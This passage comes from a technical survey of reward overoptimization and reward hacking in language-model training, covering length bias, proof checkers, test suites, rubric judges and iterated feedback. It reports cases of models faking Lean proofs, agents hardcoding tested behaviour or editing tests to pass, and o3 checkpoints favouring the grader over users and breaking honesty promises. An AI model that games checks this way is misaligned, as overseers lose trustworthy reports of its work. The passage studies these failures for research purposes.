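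Rafailov and colleagues applied Park and colleagues' length penalty to a 2.8-billion-parameter model, and it did not prevent overoptimization. At small divergences the penalized model did worse than the ordinary one, although it did better once the researchers adjusted for length. In a single dialogue run, Park and colleagues had found that the penalized model's win rate kept improving over two passes through the data, while ordinary DPO's peaked within the first tenth of a pass. Rafailov and colleagues' wider test on summaries is better evidence about overoptimization in general, and it implies that these policies could also exploit errors unrelated to length.

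### Telling the causes of growth apart

Answers can also grow when the evaluator has no preference for length. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training*, found a cause in the training loss of GRPO, which divides each response's contribution by its number of tokens. Suppose two wrong answers both have an advantage of −1. Training lowers the probability of each token with a weight of 0.01 in a 100-token answer, but only 0.001 in a 1,000-token answer. Long wrong answers are therefore penalized less per token, and the policy learns to make its wrong answers longer. For correct answers the effect reverses, since short ones get more reinforcement per token.

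The proposed fix, Dr. GRPO, removes the division by response length and also stops dividing by the standard deviation of the rewards. Liu and colleagues trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on mathematics problems with a reward of 1 for a correct final answer and 0 otherwise. Under GRPO, responses kept getting longer after the reward had nearly stopped improving. Dr. GRPO largely eliminated this growth and made wrong answers on the test problems much shorter. They also found the same division by length in five popular open-source versions of PPO, so it may have caused length growth in many published runs.

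It is a warning sign when wrong answers get longer during training but correct ones do not. *R²PO* (2026) reports that between an early checkpoint and late GRPO training, wrong answers to grade-school math problems grew from an average of 281 tokens to 295, while correct ones stayed at 212. This is weak evidence by itself, because as a model improves, the problems it still gets wrong are increasingly the hard ones, which take longer to attempt. Changing the loss and training again is a more reliable test.

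A test for length bias should hold correctness fixed and vary only length. In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) did this with math problems, giving each problem a wrong answer (184 words on average), a concise correct answer (171 words) and a wordy version of the correct answer (477 words). A reward model without length bias would score the correct answer above the wrong one equally often whether it was concise or wordy. An older model did no better than chance when the correct answer was concise, but usually scored the wordy version above the wrong answer.

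If responses grow longer because of useful reasoning, accuracy on new problems should rise, and cutting the responses back to their old length should lower it. Some growth probably does come from useful reasoning, because responses under Dr. GRPO still lengthened while the reward was rising. But signs of careful thought in the text are not enough to show that the added length is useful. Liu and colleagues found that responses in which DeepSeek-R1-Zero, an early reasoning model, reflected on its own work were not necessarily more accurate.

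The causes can also occur together. *Tackling Length Inflation Without Trade-offs* (2026) describes training an 8-billion-parameter model with GRPO against a learned reward model. This training doubled the model's average answer length on a chat benchmark from 1,171 to 2,343 tokens. The paper attributes the increase to the reward model's length bias, but the loss may also have contributed. Rescaling the reward to discourage needless length kept the average at 1,178 tokens while the benchmark score rose from 77.2 to 92.8, so most of the extra length was evidently unnecessary.

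### Correcting for length

The least intrusive correction for length changes only the final measurement. AlpacaEval, a benchmark in which a language model judges chat responses, has a length-adjusted version. According to *Brevity is the Soul of Inference Efficiency* (2026), the adjustment raised the benchmark's agreement with a large public vote on chatbots from 0.94 to 0.98. This helps developers notice padding but doesn't stop a policy from learning to pad its responses.

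Changing the reward is harder. When Singhal and colleagues subtracted a length penalty during PPO, training failed to raise the reward on two of the three datasets. They also balanced the comparison data so that longer responses won no more often than shorter ones, with mixed results. This clearly succeeded on Stack, where the answers were shorter than the starting model's and beat ordinary PPO's 57 percent of the time. On WebGPT, the reward model's accuracy dropped to 52.6 percent, close to guessing. On RLCD, the correlation between score and length fell only from 0.67 to 0.62.

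*ODIN* (2024) gives the reward model two outputs that together predict people's choices between responses. Training pushes one output to correlate with response length and the other to be uncorrelated with it, and reinforcement learning uses only the second. Accuracy on held-out comparisons was only slightly lower than an ordinary reward model's, at 69.2 percent compared with 70.1. At matched lengths, both GPT-4 and a small group of human raters preferred the resulting policies to ones trained with an ordinary reward model and a length penalty.

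*ODIN*'s reward model still favored longer responses, even though its scores had nearly zero correlation with length. When people preferred the shorter response, the model scored that response higher only 45.4 percent of the time, compared with 39.3 percent for the ordinary reward model. Since people chose the longer response in 66 percent of the test pairs, these figures imply that *ODIN*'s model favored the longer response in about 73 percent of pairs and the ordinary model in about 78 percent.

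One likely reason is that *ODIN* measures correlation across responses to many different prompts, while optimization favors some responses over others to the same prompt. *Reward Bias Substitution* (Lamparth, Fein and colleagues, 2026) found the same discrepancy in a published method that subtracts the overall trend of score with length. On AlpacaEval prompts, the method reduced the average strength of the correlation from 0.316 to 0.037 across five reward models. But among responses to the same prompt, the four strongest models now gave shorter answers higher scores, and three of them had a stronger length bias than before. On math problems, all five gave longer answers higher scores.

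Corrections for length bias can also overshoot. The developers of several newer reward models had curated the data to remove the preference for length. In the math test by Fein and colleagues, these models penalized wordy correct answers so heavily that they chose concise wrong ones more often.

### Whether the bias moves to format, tone or flattery

Once a policy can no longer gain reward from length, optimization may increase another feature the evaluator overrates. Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025), in *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, looked for such features by rewriting responses to add one at a time and comparing reward models' choices with people's. The reward models' choices differed from the human majority's more than half the time for vague answers and for jargon. For lists, which both reward models and people strongly favored, they differed only about 15 percent of the time.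 Lists may still become too common under optimization, as they did in Eisenstein and colleagues' experiments with ensembles.

Lamparth and colleagues tested whether a length penalty causes such a shift. They trained a 3-billion-parameter model with GRPO against a strong reward model, subtracting 0, 4 or 8 points per 100 tokens, with four runs at each setting. At the highest penalty, responses shortened from 204 to 170 tokens, as intended. The model's stated confidence rose from 0.80 to 0.84 and became less predictive of whether its answers were correct. Its accuracy on open-ended factual questions fell from 56 to 41 percent, while its multiple-choice accuracy did not change. Training without the penalty left confidence and factual accuracy unchanged, so the penalty caused these effects.

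The researchers' explanation is that expressing doubt takes words, and reward models already score it lower. Fein and colleagues had found that all five of their reward models scored a plainly stated wrong answer higher than the same answer with a hedge. A length penalty further favors dropping the hedge. Shorter responses may also have hurt accuracy directly, by leaving the model less room to work out an answer, and the experiment doesn't separate the two effects.

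In the training runs, the model was not significantly more likely to change its answers to please the user. A penalty on length could still favor agreement, because in a separate set of 14,375 responses to people whom Reddit users had judged to be in the wrong, those that took the person's side were about 125 characters shorter than the others.

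## Tests, proof checkers and model judges as evaluators

The argument that scores become less trustworthy with distance starts from the premise that developers know an evaluator's accuracy only on the data they tested it on. That is true of a learned reward model, but people can know that a proof checker is accurate from how it works. In Lean, a language for writing mathematics that a computer can check, a small program called the kernel verifies each step of a proof against fixed rules of logic. A proof that the kernel accepts proves the stated theorem, however rarely the reference policy would have written it. The root-mean-square error in the earlier bound is then zero, so multiplying it by any amplification factor still gives zero.

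A test suite runs a program on chosen inputs and compares the results with expected ones, so it is right about those inputs for any program but gives no information about other inputs. A language model used as a judge can score anything, but developers know its accuracy only on answers similar to those they checked it on, as they do with a reward model.

For proof checkers and test suites, distance from the reference policy therefore matters less than whether the check matches what people want and whether the policy can interfere with it. Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, warn that automatic checks seem robust but are narrow. For example, a check on the final answer gives the same score to sound reasoning and a lucky guess.

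### Proof checkers

Suppose developers want a verified sorting program and state the theorem "the output is in ascending order". A program that always returns an empty list satisfies this theorem, and Lean will accept the proof. The theorem also has to require that the output contains the same items as the input. A person or, often, another model must judge whether a formal statement captures the problem. *LongCat-Flash-Prover* (2026), which describes a 560-billion-parameter model for writing Lean proofs, uses a language model judge for this step. The judge can make mistakes, so a proof that Lean accepts may still prove the wrong statement.

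The same project shows what happens when a model can interfere with the check. The reward required Lean to accept the file and the target theorem to be unchanged, but the model could edit everything else in the file. Around step 80 of training, the pass rate surged. The model had learned to add commands and definitions that made Lean accept the file without a genuine proof. The researchers wrote a stricter check of the file's contents and resumed training from step 80. They then compared the two models on 1,024 training problems:

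| Check | Old reward, step 100 | Repaired reward, step 96 |
|---|---|---|
| Lean accepts the file | 97.9% | 69.8% |
| The target theorem is also unchanged | 97.6% | 68.6% |
| The file also contains no known cheats | 27.9% | 48.7% |

About 71 percent of the proofs that satisfied the old reward were fake. The loopholes were in the evaluation software around Lean, but Lean has had faults too. *Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking* (2026) describes a bug in versions before 4.20.0 that let one command report success when the kernel had not verified a theorem. This bug affected at least three published proofs by DeepSeek-Prover-V2. Newer tools accept only axioms on an approved list. The system in *Scaling Lean Theorem Proving for Real-World Code Verification* (2026) also has a separate agent write the theorem and freezes it, so the prover cannot choose an easier one.

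### Code that passes every test and fails the task

Suppose the task is to write a function that returns the largest number in a list, and the tests are

[3, 1, 2] → 3, [9, 4] → 9, [5] → 5.

A function that returns the first number passes all three tests, but on a shuffled list of ten different numbers it is right only one time in ten. Adding the test [1, 2] → 2 would catch this function, but not one that returns the larger of the first two numbers.

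In *Building to the Test*, Ma, Kereopa-Yorke and Schultz (2026) report a much larger case, in which they asked two commercial coding agents to rebuild an existing data table as a reusable library for a different web framework. The researchers' 222 tests operated the table in a browser, through a demonstration app that was supposed to use the library. In six runs without access to the tests, the agents wrote real but unfinished libraries that passed 148 to 189 tests. In 12 other runs, the agents could run the tests but not read their code. They ran the tests in 11 of these runs and passed 221 or 222 each time.

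In seven of those 11 runs, however, the agent had written some of the tested behavior directly into the demonstration app, while the library's version was unused or missing. One agent delivered a single 1,758-line file and no library. In another run, the researchers disabled the library's code for resizing columns, and all 29 resizing tests still passed. The test results were correct, but no test checked whether the code was in the library. Feedback from the tests was enough to produce this failure without any training during the experiment.

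*SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) measured how much visible tests overstate the quality of agents' code on 30 larger programming tasks. The visible tests check features one at a time, and hidden tests combine the same features. Agents passed nearly all the visible tests. One agent did so with a 2,900-line compiler that looked up the test programs in a table instead of compiling them. The largest gap between visible and hidden pass rates was 21 percentage points on tasks with reference solutions under 10,000 lines, and 100 points on tasks with reference solutions over 25,000 lines. Giving agents more attempts did not reliably close the gap.

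Zhao and colleagues count the whole gap as reward hacking, which seems too broad because code written without reward hacking can also fail when features interact. That may be why weaker models had larger gaps in their experiments. *Chasing the Public Score* (2026), by contrast, reports that stronger agents exploited a visible score more often.

*ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) removed this ambiguity by changing tests to contradict the written task, so an agent could pass only by violating its instructions. When the paper changed one expected result in each task of SWE-bench, a collection of real software repairs, GPT-5 passed 76 percent of the tasks, but it passed only 2.9 percent on short programming puzzles. Some agents edited the tests, while others wrote code that recognized the test inputs or redefined "equals" so that every comparison succeeded.

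Hiding the tests cut cheating to nearly zero, but also lowered performance on the original tasks. On tasks with two contradictory tests, letting GPT-5 stop and report a problem reduced its cheating from 54 to 9 percent. *Shortcutting the Fix* (2026) found that newer agents still tried to exploit information revealing the solution on 59 to 91 percent of tasks in a multilingual version of SWE-bench. Telling them to solve the problem independently reduced this to between 9 and 14 percent.

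### Training against flawed tests

Weak tests can inflate the reward without making the trained model much worse. Zhang (2026), in *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on 250 short programming tasks, with five random seeds, 400 steps and no KL penalty. Half the runs used the tasks' original tests, about three per task, and the other half used about 105 different tests per task. The weak tests inflated the reward by 8.4 points. An audit of the 2,821 rewarded programs that failed the larger suite confirmed that about 48 percent were wrong. Yet on new tasks, the models trained with the larger suite did only 0.2 percentage points better, and Zhang ruled out an advantage of more than 0.75 points with 95 percent confidence.

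The wrongly accepted programs did not become more common during training, and the untrained model already wrote them. This roughly fits the earlier result that an accept-or-reject evaluator leaves the mix of honest and faulty answers on each prompt unchanged at the optimum. Zhang limits the conclusion to small models, short tasks and 400 steps.

The contrast with the Lean model probably depends on how widely each exploit works. A KL penalty cannot explain the difference, since neither run used one. Zhang's wrong programs each exploited a gap in the tests for one task, so rewarding one of them taught the model little about passing other tests. The tricks with Lean files could work on many theorems, and every success reinforced them. *LLMs Gaming Verifiers* (2026) describes another widely usable shortcut, in a task where models had to infer a general rule from examples. The checker tested only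 whether an answer fitted those examples, and training with it led the models to stop looking for rules. A checker that also required the answer to hold in logically equivalent versions of the task eliminated the shortcut.

### Drawing programs until one passes

An imperfect test also limits what developers can gain from repeated sampling. Let p be the chance that a model writes a correct program in one attempt, and q the chance that it writes a wrong program that passes. If correct programs always pass, the first program to pass is correct with probability

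p / (p + q),

however many attempts it took. Suppose half the tasks are easy, with p = 0.5 and q = 0.01, and half are hard, with p = 0.01 and q = 0.05. Accepted programs are then correct 98 percent of the time on easy tasks but only 17 percent on hard ones. The last column of the table gives one point for each correct program and subtracts one for each wrong program accepted.

| Attempts allowed | Tasks with an accepted program | Accepted programs that are correct | Average score |
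|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 29% | 89% | 0.23 |
| 4 | 58% | 83% | 0.38 |
| 100 | 99.9% | 57% | 0.15 |

Four attempts give the best score. Later attempts at a task are no worse than earlier ones, but most of the tasks still unsolved by then are hard. *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling* (2024) found this pattern with unit tests written by people. It also found that wrong programs from weaker models passed the tests more often, so these models could not match the accuracy of stronger ones by sampling more. *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (2026) confirmed the link between a model's accuracy and its rate of false passes on three sets of programming tasks.

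Distance from the original model is a poor warning sign here, because sampling programs until one passes moves the policy only log(1/0.06) = 2.8 nats on the hard tasks, where the pass rate is 0.06. Capping the number of attempts helps because it leaves many hard tasks unanswered.

### Rubrics under long training

Many tasks have no exact check, so developers write a *rubric*, or list of criteria, for each prompt. A model judge marks each criterion as met or not, and the reward is the weighted share of criteria met.

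In *Rubric Dropout*, Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026) trained an 8-billion-parameter model on medical questions for 600 steps, with GPT-4o-mini as the judge. Every 20 steps, a stronger judge, Claude Sonnet 4.6, scored the model's answers to questions from a different benchmark. Both judges' scores rose until about step 240, when the stronger judge's score peaked at 31.2 percent. It then averaged 28.2 percent over the last 200 steps, while the training judge's score kept rising to 72 percent. On science questions, the stronger judge's score fell from 67.5 percent near step 200 to about 46 percent at step 600.

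Yang and colleagues suspect that criteria such as "well-organized" let one superficial trick earn reward on many prompts, because they recur in many rubrics. Leaving out a random half of the criteria at each training step raised the average science score late in training from 50.4 to 57.4 percent, though scores still fell after their peak.

In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) separated errors by the judge from faults in the rubric. They compared GPT-4o-mini with a more accurate judge, GPT-OSS-120B, and used three frontier models as a reference panel. During training, the share of newly credited medical criteria that the whole panel rejected rose from 39 to 65 percent with GPT-4o-mini as the judge, but stayed between 15 and 21 percent with GPT-OSS-120B.

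The rubric remained a problem even with the stronger judge. With the rubric, the panel preferred the trained model's medical answers on 85.8 percent of prompts, but without it, the panel preferred the original model's answers on 78.4 percent. About 90 percent of the rubrics' weight rewarded answers for including something, and less than 9 percent went to correctness or avoiding faults. Training made answers more complete but also longer, less relevant and less accurate. As with the sorting theorem, applying the criteria correctly was not enough. Each setting had only one training run, and the panel may share some of the judges' errors.

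### A judge that stayed accurate

The November 2026 study *Calibrated Decision Rewards* is the best evidence here that a judge can remain reliable as the policy changes. Without seeing the answer key, the judge, built on a 27-billion-parameter model, estimates the probability that a math answer is correct. The researchers adjusted its probabilities using 1,024 labeled answers from four other models, then kept the adjustment fixed. They trained a 1.7-billion-parameter policy for 100 steps, with 256 answers per step, and checked all 25,600 answers against the answer key.

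The judge's probabilities differed from the actual share of correct answers by 0.074 on average, compared with 0.141 for an ordinary judge built on the same model. The policy's accuracy on a standard set of 500 problems rose from 72.2 to 76.8 percent. Training on the answer key gave 76.9 percent, and training on random rewards gave 72.8 percent.

A hundred steps may be too few to show that this success would last, since Yang and colleagues' scores did not diverge until after step 200, although steps in different training runs are not directly comparable. The judge was also about 16 times the size of the policy and may have been able to solve most of the problems itself. A policy as capable as its judge might find errors in the judge's grading that this smaller policy could not. The study used a single random seed.

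The researchers could measure the judge's accuracy because they had an answer key, but developers most need judges for tasks without one, where "correct" is harder to define. Even in mathematics, the judge became overconfident when the researchers trained another policy only on hard problems. On average, it gave answers a 28 percent probability of being correct, when 17 percent were. In a separate test on code, answers it scored above 0.9 were right only 74 percent of the time.

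The result still has some value even though the policy is small, because small models can exploit a weak evaluator. In *Don't Peek at the Answer*, Ye, Zhang and colleagues (2026) studied training that rewards a model for agreeing with the majority of its own answers. Accuracy rose and then collapsed as the models, including one with 1.7 billion parameters, began giving the same final answer to different problems.

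### What a distance limit adds to an exact check

Exact checking removes one reason for a distance limit. A proof checker is as reliable on unfamiliar proofs as on familiar ones, and checking a final answer against a correct answer key is nearly as reliable. This supports the recipes that drop the KL penalty for such tasks, at least with respect to the evaluator's accuracy.

A distance limit is a weak defense against a badly chosen theorem, missing tests or tampering. As in the earlier examples, the reward for passing far outweighs a small KL penalty, and a large penalty suppresses rare honest solutions as much as equally rare tricks. In the experiments on Lean proofs, rule-finding and software repairs, researchers reduced cheating by fixing the check or restricting access to it.

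A distance limit is still useful for model judges, because nobody knows in advance how accurate they are on new kinds of answers. Fresh labels can provide some of that information. *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (2026) proposes checking some responses for correctness during training and using the results to correct the updates. In simple simulated decision problems, this reduced reward hacking and increased correctness.

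## Whether better evaluators widen the validated region or move the failures

Fixing a check usually makes the known exploit rarer. The researchers who repaired the Lean check found fewer fake proofs afterward, but they could count only the kinds of cheating they already knew about. An improved evaluator may leave no easy flaw for the policy to exploit, or it may just make the next flaw the most rewarding one.

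An improvement to an evaluator *widens the validated region* if, at the same distance from the reference policy, it also reduces the evaluator's error on kinds of response that nobody targeted. It *moves the failures* if it reduces error only where developers patched the evaluator, and optimization then produces another kind of response that the evaluator overrates.

Suppose an evaluator overrates made-up citations by 1 point and false certainty by 0.9 points. The reference policy produces each in one response in a thousand, and all responses are actually equally good. One team corrects only the score for made-up citations. Another team retrains the evaluator and halves both scoring errors. The table uses the exponential formula for the best KL-penalized policy.

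| Evaluator | Root-mean-square error on reference responses | Average error after optimization, β = 0.1 | Average error at 6 nats |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.043 | 0.94 | 0.94 |
| Citations fixed | 0.028 | 0.80 | 0.82 |
| Both errors halved | 0.021 | 0.09 | 0.47 |

The two improved evaluators look similar on held-out data but lead to very different policies. With citations fixed, false certainty rises from 26 to 89 percent of responses at β = 0.1, so the failure has mostly moved from citations to false certainty. Halving both errors helps at any distance. Part of its advantage at β = 0.1 comes from the policy moving only 0.7 nats, so the test compares errors at the same distance.

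To run this test, developers have to optimize a new policy against the improved evaluator, because rescoring the old policy's responses would show only that the patch works. They also need an independent measure of true reward. The length penalty that made a model overconfident fails this test.

### Fresh labels on the policy's own outputs

The best evidence that better evaluators widen the validated region comes from repeated rounds of feedback, in which developers collect new comparisons on the current policy's responses, retrain the reward model and optimize again. Optimization produces responses that the reward model overrates, and people then label them, so developers don't have to guess in advance what will go wrong.

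Gao and colleagues used their formula for reinforcement learning to estimate the benefit. True reward at distance d, the square root of the KL divergence, is d(α − β·log d), where this β is a fitted coefficient and not the KL penalty. If developers split the distance into k equal rounds and retrain the reward model before each one, a single round gains

(d/k) · (α − β·log(d/k)).

Adding up k such rounds gives

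d · (α − β·log d + β·log k).

Retraining therefore adds β·d·log k to the gain. A single round that stops at its peak gains β·d, so splitting the same distance into k rounds multiplies the gain by 1 + log k. Two rounds would gain 1.7 times as much as one, and four would gain 2.4 times as much.

The calculation assumes that distances add across rounds and that α and β stay the same. The second assumption requires every new reward model to be as accurate around the current policy as the first one was around the initial policy. That takes new labels each round, and it becomes more difficult to achieve if the remaining errors are subtler. The formula also cannot hold for a very large number of rounds, because the predicted gain grows without limit. Gao and colleagues expected it to fail once each round covered too short a distance.

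*Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022) was an early use of repeated rounds of RLHF. According to *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi, 2025), its researchers were trying to fix reward models that were unreliable at high scores, where there was little data. They restarted the policy from the supervised model in every round.

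Wolf and colleagues studied the method in a controlled setting. A gold reward model with 7 billion parameters labeled comparisons on 1,000 instructions per round. The researchers trained proxies with 70 or 160 million parameters, then optimized a 410-million-parameter policy with PPO. Most results cover four rounds and eight random seeds.

With the policy restarted each round and the reward model trained on all the comparisons so far, the gap between proxy and true reward narrowed from round to round. In the first round, true reward fell below zero once the reported KL divergence passed about 200 nats. By the fourth round, true reward stayed positive even at large divergences.

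The amount of data alone probably doesn't explain the improvement, even though the fourth reward model was trained on four times as many comparisons as the first. Another variant trained each reward model only on the newest comparisons, so the amount of data never grew. It still did much better than the first round, though not as well as keeping all the data. Labels on an optimized policy's responses were evidently more useful than the same number of labels on the initial policy's responses. This meets the test for widening, because the error fell at a given distance although nobody had targeted particular failures.

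The wider region still had a limit. Wolf and colleagues also compared the full distributions of proxy and gold scores, which grew apart at large KL divergences in every round, though fastest in the first. A little overoptimization remained after four rounds with every method, and the gains had become small after three. Comparison with the gold model would also not have revealed any errors that it shared with the proxies.

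Small later gains are consistent with the formula, because log k rises by 0.69 in the second round, 0.41 in the third and 0.29 in the fourth. But the formula assumes that each round continues from the last, and the successful variants restarted the policy each round. The variant that continued from the previous round performed worst, and its average true reward never rose above zero in the third and fourth rounds.

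The likely reason is that its rounds were too long. Each ran for 6,000 steps with a very weak KL penalty, and the first had already gone well past the peak. Under the formula, a round that goes far enough past its peak loses true reward, and repeating it adds another loss. The policy's outputs had also become less varied, so later rounds had fewer alternatives to reinforce. Starting each new round from a point partway back toward the initial policy helped on average, but did not fix the runs that had overoptimized most. Fresh labels seem to work best when they are collected before the policy has badly overoptimized.

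Their value also depends on how well a label on one response carries over to others. In the model behind the scaling law of Aouad and colleagues, every response has an independent reward, and M comparisons justify a KL divergence of roughly log(pM) nats, where p is the share of responses relevant to a prompt. With p = 0.01 and 300,000 comparisons, that is 8 nats, and ten times as much data adds only 2.3 more. Aouad and colleagues leave adaptive collection, in which earlier results guide the choice of new pairs, to future work. Within their model, it would not raise this limit, because finding one good response does not help find another. The benefit that Wolf and colleagues measured must therefore come from the tendency of similar responses to be similarly good, which the model leaves out.

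### Reward models that label their own data

Human labels are expensive, so some researchers try to keep the reward model up to date without them. *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (Huang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) proposes a method called R2M, in which the reward model takes the policy's internal features as input along with the text of each response. After every policy update, the reward model also trains on comparisons built from its own scores, with the highest-scored response to each prompt as the winner and the lowest-scored as the loser.

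With an 8-billion-parameter policy, R2M achieved a length-adjusted win rate of 34.5 percent on AlpacaEval, compared with 28.4 percent for the same reinforcement learning algorithm with a frozen reward model. Answers became slightly shorter, so padding does not explain the gain. The reward model's accuracy on a separate set of comparisons rose from 72.3 to 78.6 percent. Those comparisons did not come from the optimized policy, however, so the higher accuracy doesn't establish that the scores became more reliable on the kinds of answers the policy had shifted toward.

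Self-labeling can reinforce the reward model's errors. If the model overrates made-up citations, it labels a response that contains them the winner, and the next update makes it overrate them more. One of the paper's comparisons suggests that this can lower win rates. When the researchers updated only the scoring layer on its own labels, without the policy's features, the win rate on summaries was 66.9 percent, compared with 75.3 percent for a frozen reward model. The full method reached 81.6 percent, so the policy's features apparently contained useful information that the reward model lacked, though they cannot replace evidence about what people want.

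Wang and colleagues argue that this problem is general, and that a policy and an evaluator that adapt to each other often settle on shared blind spots instead of removing them. This outcome is easy to imagine with self-labeling, but Wolf and colleagues show that it can be avoided, at least for a few rounds, when the labels come from outside the loop.

### Failures that move out of sight

A policy can learn to pursue a high score from the evaluator as a goal in itself. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, call this *reward-seeking* and measure it by changing what a model believes about its grader, the process that scores its outputs. They fine-tuned two copies of a model on thousands of synthetic documents, such as news articles and internal memos. One copy's documents described a grader that preferred one coding style and users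 who preferred the opposite. The other copy's documents reversed these preferences. If each copy then wrote code in the style it believed the grader preferred, the model was putting the grader's preferences ahead of the users'.

The researchers needed this contrast because, in early tests that described only one party's preference, models assumed that the other parties shared it. A model trying to please users could therefore look like one trying to please the grader.

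They applied the method to saved versions of OpenAI's o3 from a training run without safety training. On average across 14 coding evaluations, later versions increasingly sided with the grader over users or OpenAI's leadership. Choices that didn't involve the grader changed comparatively little, which suggests the model had not simply become more responsive to the documents.

Another test forced the model to choose between keeping an explicit promise to be honest and completing its task:

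| Version of o3 | Broke the promise, believing the grader rewards completion | Broke the promise, believing the grader rewards honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% |

The belief multiplied the odds of breaking the promise by about 2 for the early version and 68 for the late one. But the late version was also more honest than the early one when it believed the grader rewarded honesty. With a model like this, a better evaluator should improve behavior wherever the model believes the evaluator applies. Failures would concentrate where the model expects no grading or has learned what the grader misses. Ordinary held-out tests could easily miss these failures because the tests look like grading too.

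This is indirect evidence about better evaluators, since Højmark and colleagues varied the model's beliefs about the grader rather than the grader itself. The trend also differed in size across evaluations, and the models had none of the safety training that a released model would receive.

### Traits that spread without being scored

Even an evaluator with no errors can make an unwanted trait more common. Let s be 1 for responses with some trait and 0 for the rest, and let w be the ratio of a response's new probability to its old one. The average of w under the old policy is 1, so the trait's share of responses changes by

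E_new[s] − E_old[s] = E_old[w·s] − E_old[w]·E_old[s] = Cov_old(w, s).

This is a form of the Price equation from evolutionary biology. A trait spreads if it tends to occur in the responses that training makes more likely, whether or not the evaluator scores it. Suppose half of a policy's attempts succeed, and some trait appears in 60 percent of the successes and 40 percent of the failures. If training makes every attempt succeed and changes nothing else, the trait's share rises from 50 to 60 percent.

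*Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) tested the equation on a simple policy with 512 prompts and 16 possible actions for each. The reward depended on the quality of the action, and the researchers constructed traits that were correlated with quality but were not part of the reward. Traits became more common if they were positively correlated with quality and rarer if they were negatively correlated with it.

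The same reasoning applies when training covers many kinds of tasks. More varied training should favor general strategies over tricks that work in only one environment, because general strategies correlate with success throughout training.

Suppose every update that reinforces a behavior raises its odds by 1 percent. After 1,000 updates in one environment, the odds of a trick that works only there and the odds of a strategy that works everywhere have both grown by a factor of about 21,000. If the 1,000 updates are instead spread equally over 100 environments, each local trick is reinforced only ten times and its odds grow by a factor of about 1.1, while the general strategy's odds still grow by a factor of about 21,000.

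Training on more varied data, the usual advice, should suppress exploits that depend on one faulty check. But a model that infers what each grader rewards can still score well in every environment. Højmark and colleagues make a similar argument about adding cases where a simple proxy and the goal disagree. These cases normally penalize relying on the proxy, but a competent reward-seeker infers what the grader rewards there too.

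The same argument also favors honest effort, which works across environments too, so variety alone does not determine which of the two strategies a model learns. Reward-seeking has the advantage wherever a grader rewards something other than the intended behavior. More accurate graders reduce that advantage, although they may not remove a habit the model has already learned.

### How much information a safe objective needs

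A theoretical argument suggests that patching a fixed evaluator might never be enough for a sufficiently capable agent. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) studies objectives that score only outcomes, not the actions that lead to them. In its model, the designer chooses a proxy reward in advance. The agent then learns exactly how its environment works and finds the policy with the highest proxy reward.

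Their definition of catastrophe uses two baselines. V₀ is the average true reward of the best policy chosen without knowing anything about the environment or the goal. A robot controlled by a random network, for instance, will probably just fall over. V̄ is the best average true reward that a capable agent can achieve by maximizing a reward function that contains no information about the goal. They expect V̄ to be much lower, because such an agent would be good at rearranging the world for no useful purpose. An outcome is catastrophic if its average true reward falls below V†, a threshold between the two baselines.

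Let σ̄ be the standard deviation of true reward in the second baseline. Let p be the largest chance, averaged over possible environments, that a capable agent could bring about any one particular outcome. If the proxy is safe, then under the theorem's assumptions

information in the proxy about true reward ≥ (1/p) · KL(V† ‖ V̄ + σ̄/2),

where the KL divergence is between two biased coins that land heads with the given probabilities. With logarithms to base 2, the result is in bits.

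The paper's simplest case shows where the factor 1/p comes from. Every outcome is either safe, with a true reward of 1, or unsafe, with a true reward of 0. Suppose one outcome in a thousand is safe and, independently, one in a million is attainable. To model this, we can sort the outcomes at random into a million groups and make one randomly chosen group attainable. The agent will bring about the highest-scoring outcome in that group.

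The designer doesn't know which group it will be. For the agent to have an even chance of a safe outcome, the proxy has to put a safe outcome first in about half of all the groups. The information this takes is, on average, at least

0.5 · log₂(0.5/0.001) + 0.5 · log₂(0.5/0.999) ≈ 4 bits per group.

This KL divergence is the same as that of the half-and-half citation policy, 2.76 nats. Nothing learned about one group helps with another, so the total is about 4 million bits.

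Four million bits, or half a megabyte, is a lot to convey through comparisons. Ranking nine responses gives at most 18.5 bits, so the roughly 33,000 rankings behind InstructGPT's reward model contained at most about 610,000 bits. But reward models also start from language models, whose training text contains a great deal of information about what people want.

Marklund and colleagues expect realistic cases to need far more. For a coding agent that manages an energy grid, they suggest that specifying a single outcome might take terabytes, and that the designer might have to specify millions or billions of them. Terabytes seems much too high an estimate of the KL factor, which depends on how rare safe outcomes are, not on how long they take to describe. For the factor to reach a terabyte, safe outcomes would have to be rarer than one in 2 to the power of 8 trillion.

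The theorem also assumes that every outcome's true reward is independent of every other's, so nothing learned about one outcome generalizes to another. The researchers relax this assumption by grouping outcomes into known clusters, where outcomes in the same cluster have the same reward and rewards are independent between clusters. The factor 1/p then depends on the chance of reaching any outcome in a cluster. They argue that this barely helps, because similar outcomes tend to be either all attainable or all unattainable.

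The result depends heavily on that last step. Take a cluster of 1,000 similar outcomes, each attainable with probability 0.001. If either all of them are attainable or none are, the factor is still 1,000. If each is attainable independently of the others, the agent can reach at least one of them 63 percent of the time, and the factor falls to 1.6. A broad goal such as "the power stays on and the safety limits are unchanged" can usually be met in some way, so it is closer to the second case. The theorem therefore explains well how specifying a goal in advance could become impossible, but it is weak evidence that doing so is impossible in practice.

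It also applies only to objectives fixed in advance. In the simple case, a designer who could wait to see which group was attainable would need about 4 bits instead of 4 million. Collecting fresh labels on the current policy's outputs has the same advantage, since people judge only what the policy has learned to do. Marklund and colleagues likewise suggest continuing to learn preferences as the agent acts. That helps only if people can recognize a bad outcome before it causes serious harm.

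Another of their theorems shows that limited optimization can still be useful. They replace the full maximizer with a policy that maximizes

λ · (proxy reward) − KL(policy ‖ starting policy),

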